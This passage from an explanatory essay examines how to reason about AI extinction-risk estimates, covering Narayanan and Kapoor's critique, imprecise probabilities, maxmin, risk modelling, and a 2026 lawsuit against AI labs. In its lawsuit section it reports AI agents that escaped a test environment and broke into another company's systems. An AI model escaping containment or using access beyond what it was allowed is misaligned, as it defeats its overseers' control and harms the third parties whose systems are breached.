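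Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to convince a sceptic of a forecast. An inductive argument relies on similar past events, and there have been none. A deductive argument relies on a trusted theory of how the event comes about, as with asteroids. The nearest equivalents for AI are attempts to estimate how much computing a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions tenuous, and the estimates would not measure the risk of losing control anyway. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's track record, which their argument about F and G was meant to rule out for rare events. They conclude that the number is a guess, and that an official who relies on it has no explanation to give.

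Narayanan and Kapoor apply this standard mainly to high estimates. In a footnote, they grant that there might also be reasons why forecasters underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons out because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase it.

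The one-sided burden of proof is defensible as a rule about who must give reasons. A court can acquit because the prosecution's evidence is weak, without believing that the defendant is innocent. But failing to prove that a risk is high isn't evidence that it is low. The prediction that restrictions would probably make matters worse is also a forecast about existential risk, and it has no more past cases to support it than the forecasts the critics reject.

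The presumption in favour of freedom is also weaker when using it may endanger others. Someone who might die in an AI disaster can also demand that the state explain why it lets companies take the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against an official whose only reason for a costly ban is a survey estimate of 5%. It doesn't rule out a ban based on other reasons, such as what existing systems have done.

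Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. For climate change, one can estimate what would happen with no effort to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as an ordinary part of developing them. A government can still compare two specific courses of action without defining a world in which nobody takes any precautions, so the reader went too far in thinking that probabilities are useless for AI. But the government needs an estimate of the risk under each course of action, and surveys of the overall risk don't provide those estimates.

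### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds every single number arbitrary can use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. Take again the choice between a first programme that would cut this century's chance of extinction by a tenth and a second that is certain to save 100,000 lives. Suppose the officials who have to choose think the chance of extinction is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and can't narrow it further. With a population of 8 billion, these are the expected deaths, counting the 100,000 people whom only the second programme would save:

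| Chance of extinction | Fund the first programme | Fund the second programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 million | 8.0 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 172,000 | 80,000 |

The first programme is better at the top of the range and the second at the bottom, so the officials can't rank them. This differs from a tie, which would break if the second programme saved 110,000 people instead. Here, each programme would still be better at one end of the range.

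The two programmes are equally good when the chance of extinction is 1 in 8,000. If the officials' whole range of estimates lay above that, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, they could choose the first programme without settling on a number. They need more precision only when their range includes 1 in 8,000. But the calculation assumes that the first programme would cut the risk by a tenth, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

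When the range does include the break-even point, the officials need another rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1989, now called maxmin. Under maxmin, the officials find the worst expected result of each option across the range and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here they would choose the programme against extinction, because its worst result is 7.3 million expected deaths, compared with 8.0 million for the alternative.

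Critics who reject expected value because the probabilities are uncertain may end up with a more cautious policy. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Freitas-Groff (2020) rejected Masrani's criticism of expected value and used maxmin to argue that giving it up might change the kind of longtermism one accepts without refuting longtermism. A person who followed maxmin would plan for the most pessimistic probabilities, and so would probably concentrate on preventing terrible long-term outcomes. But Freitas-Groff agreed with Masrani that people invent probabilities too freely and pay too little attention to base rates.

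A weakness of maxmin is that the most alarming probability in the range determines the choice. Adding one more pessimist to the panel can change the policy, however poor that person's reasons are. Maxmin also doesn't always favour intervention. If the first programme might backfire and raise the chance of extinction by a tenth, its worst result becomes 8.9 million expected deaths, and maxmin rejects it.

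### Not knowing whether an action helps

Ranges cause more trouble when they cover all the consequences of an action. Helping a stranger across the road might affect who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Not helping could do the same, and we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be worse in one case than in the other, so they plausibly cancel. Before her paper with MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves contrasted such cases with what she called complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for instance, may change the size of a population for generations, with some good results and some bad.

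The philosopher Andreas Mogensen combined this problem with imprecise probabilities. He considered a rule that permits any option unless another is better under every probability in the range. The indirect effects of charity are so large and uncertain that the rule may fail to rank a malaria charity above one that grants wishes to sick children. Few people would accept that conclusion, so it can be a reason to doubt either the rule or such wide ranges.

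Work from 2025 applies the same doubt to the value of survival. We don't know whether the long-run future will contain more good than bad, and if our estimate of its net value ranges from very bad to very good, a longtermist can't say whether preventing extinction helps. One writer argued that any precise probability here is arbitrary because nothing favours it over many others. A critic answered that we shouldn't give up a method because it seems arbitrary unless somebody offers a less arbitrary one.

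The critic is right that people have to act somehow. But suppose the evidence supports 49% and 51% equally well as the chance that the future is good, and that the good and bad outcomes are equally large. Then whether preventing extinction has positive or negative expected value depends on a choice nobody can justify, and it is better to recognize this than to hide it behind a single figure. This doubt does much less to weaken the case for preventing extinction for the sake of the 8 billion people now alive, because that case doesn't depend on the value of the far future.

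### Policies for the whole range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is so strict that house insurance fails it, because insuring a house that can't burn down wastes money. Choosing only policies that do good at the lowest estimate makes the choice depend entirely on that estimate, much as maxmin makes it depend on the highest. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked for a further condition, that policies also do well if the risk is high.

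Analysts who work on decisions under deep uncertainty look for options that do acceptably in every plausible case. A comment on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* recommends this approach and argues that a decision maker who wants to halve the odds of something needs to know what would halve them, not whether they started at 27.45%. That works for choosing between two equally expensive ways of halving a risk, but deciding how much to spend still requires knowing whether the risk is nearer 27% or 0.0027%.

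Some measures are robust, meaning they are worth taking whatever the existential risk. Better containment in virus laboratories would prevent ordinary infections even if no laboratory ever started a pandemic, and a duty to report serious AI incidents would produce useful information with fairly little burden. But halting the development of more capable AI could be well justified if the risk is 10% and a very serious mistake if it is one in a million, so robustness alone can't settle whether to do it.

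### Measuring the steps

Researchers who model the risks of AI have started with smaller disasters, for which some data exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some forms of loss of control. Risk modelling is needed partly for legal reasons. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and a California law requires developers to assess risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

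One method breaks a risk into the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. For example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $300 million. Analysts take the baseline from historical records and ask experts how an AI system's score on a hacking test should change each input. They use ranges for the inputs and run the calculation many times, so the result is also a range.

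A critic can attack any step of such a model separately, and some of the steps can be compared with what later happens. Jackson and colleagues also say that building a model helps before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. But they list serious gaps:

- Tests show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often people will use it or how much damage they will do.
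- Incident records seldom say whether AI was involved. As more attackers use it, researchers will also find it harder to learn what attacks looked like without it.
- Experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them. Questioning them properly takes time, money and an experienced facilitator, and their answers can still be biased.
- Inputs may depend on each other. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten inputs have 45.

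Some teams have also tried replacing human experts with language models, which is cheaper. But if the models share their errors, as Kauk's 241 may have, adding more won't help much. None of this yields a probability of extinction, but it could show a regulator whether a new system makes a particular kind of attack more likely, which is closer to what a regulator has to decide.

### Executives' warnings in court

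On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They say in the complaint that the companies put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on extremely destructive outcomes, including the death of everyone on Earth.

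So the suit does appeal to the defendants' own probabilities. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that it cites comments about the destruction of civilisation by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* mentions Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that things go "really, really badly", but as background to the case, not as a quotation from the complaint. That phrase is vaguer than extinction, so the 25% isn't comparable with the XPT's extinction estimates.

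The legal claims don't depend on a particular probability. The nonprofits argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They cite past incidents, such as AI agents that escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's systems. If the owner of a dam says it has a 1 in 4 chance of bursting, the people downstream don't need to verify that estimate before asking why the owner is still filling it.

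Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to part of this. An executive's guess isn't better founded because it is also an admission, and a judge who ordered a freeze because of the odds alone would be relying on a number nobody can explain. The incidents are much better evidence that the companies can't fully control their systems, but they don't show how likely a global catastrophe is.

Florida's separate case against OpenAI got further without such odds. The state sued in June 2026 over harm to children and the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, the Hindustan Times reports.
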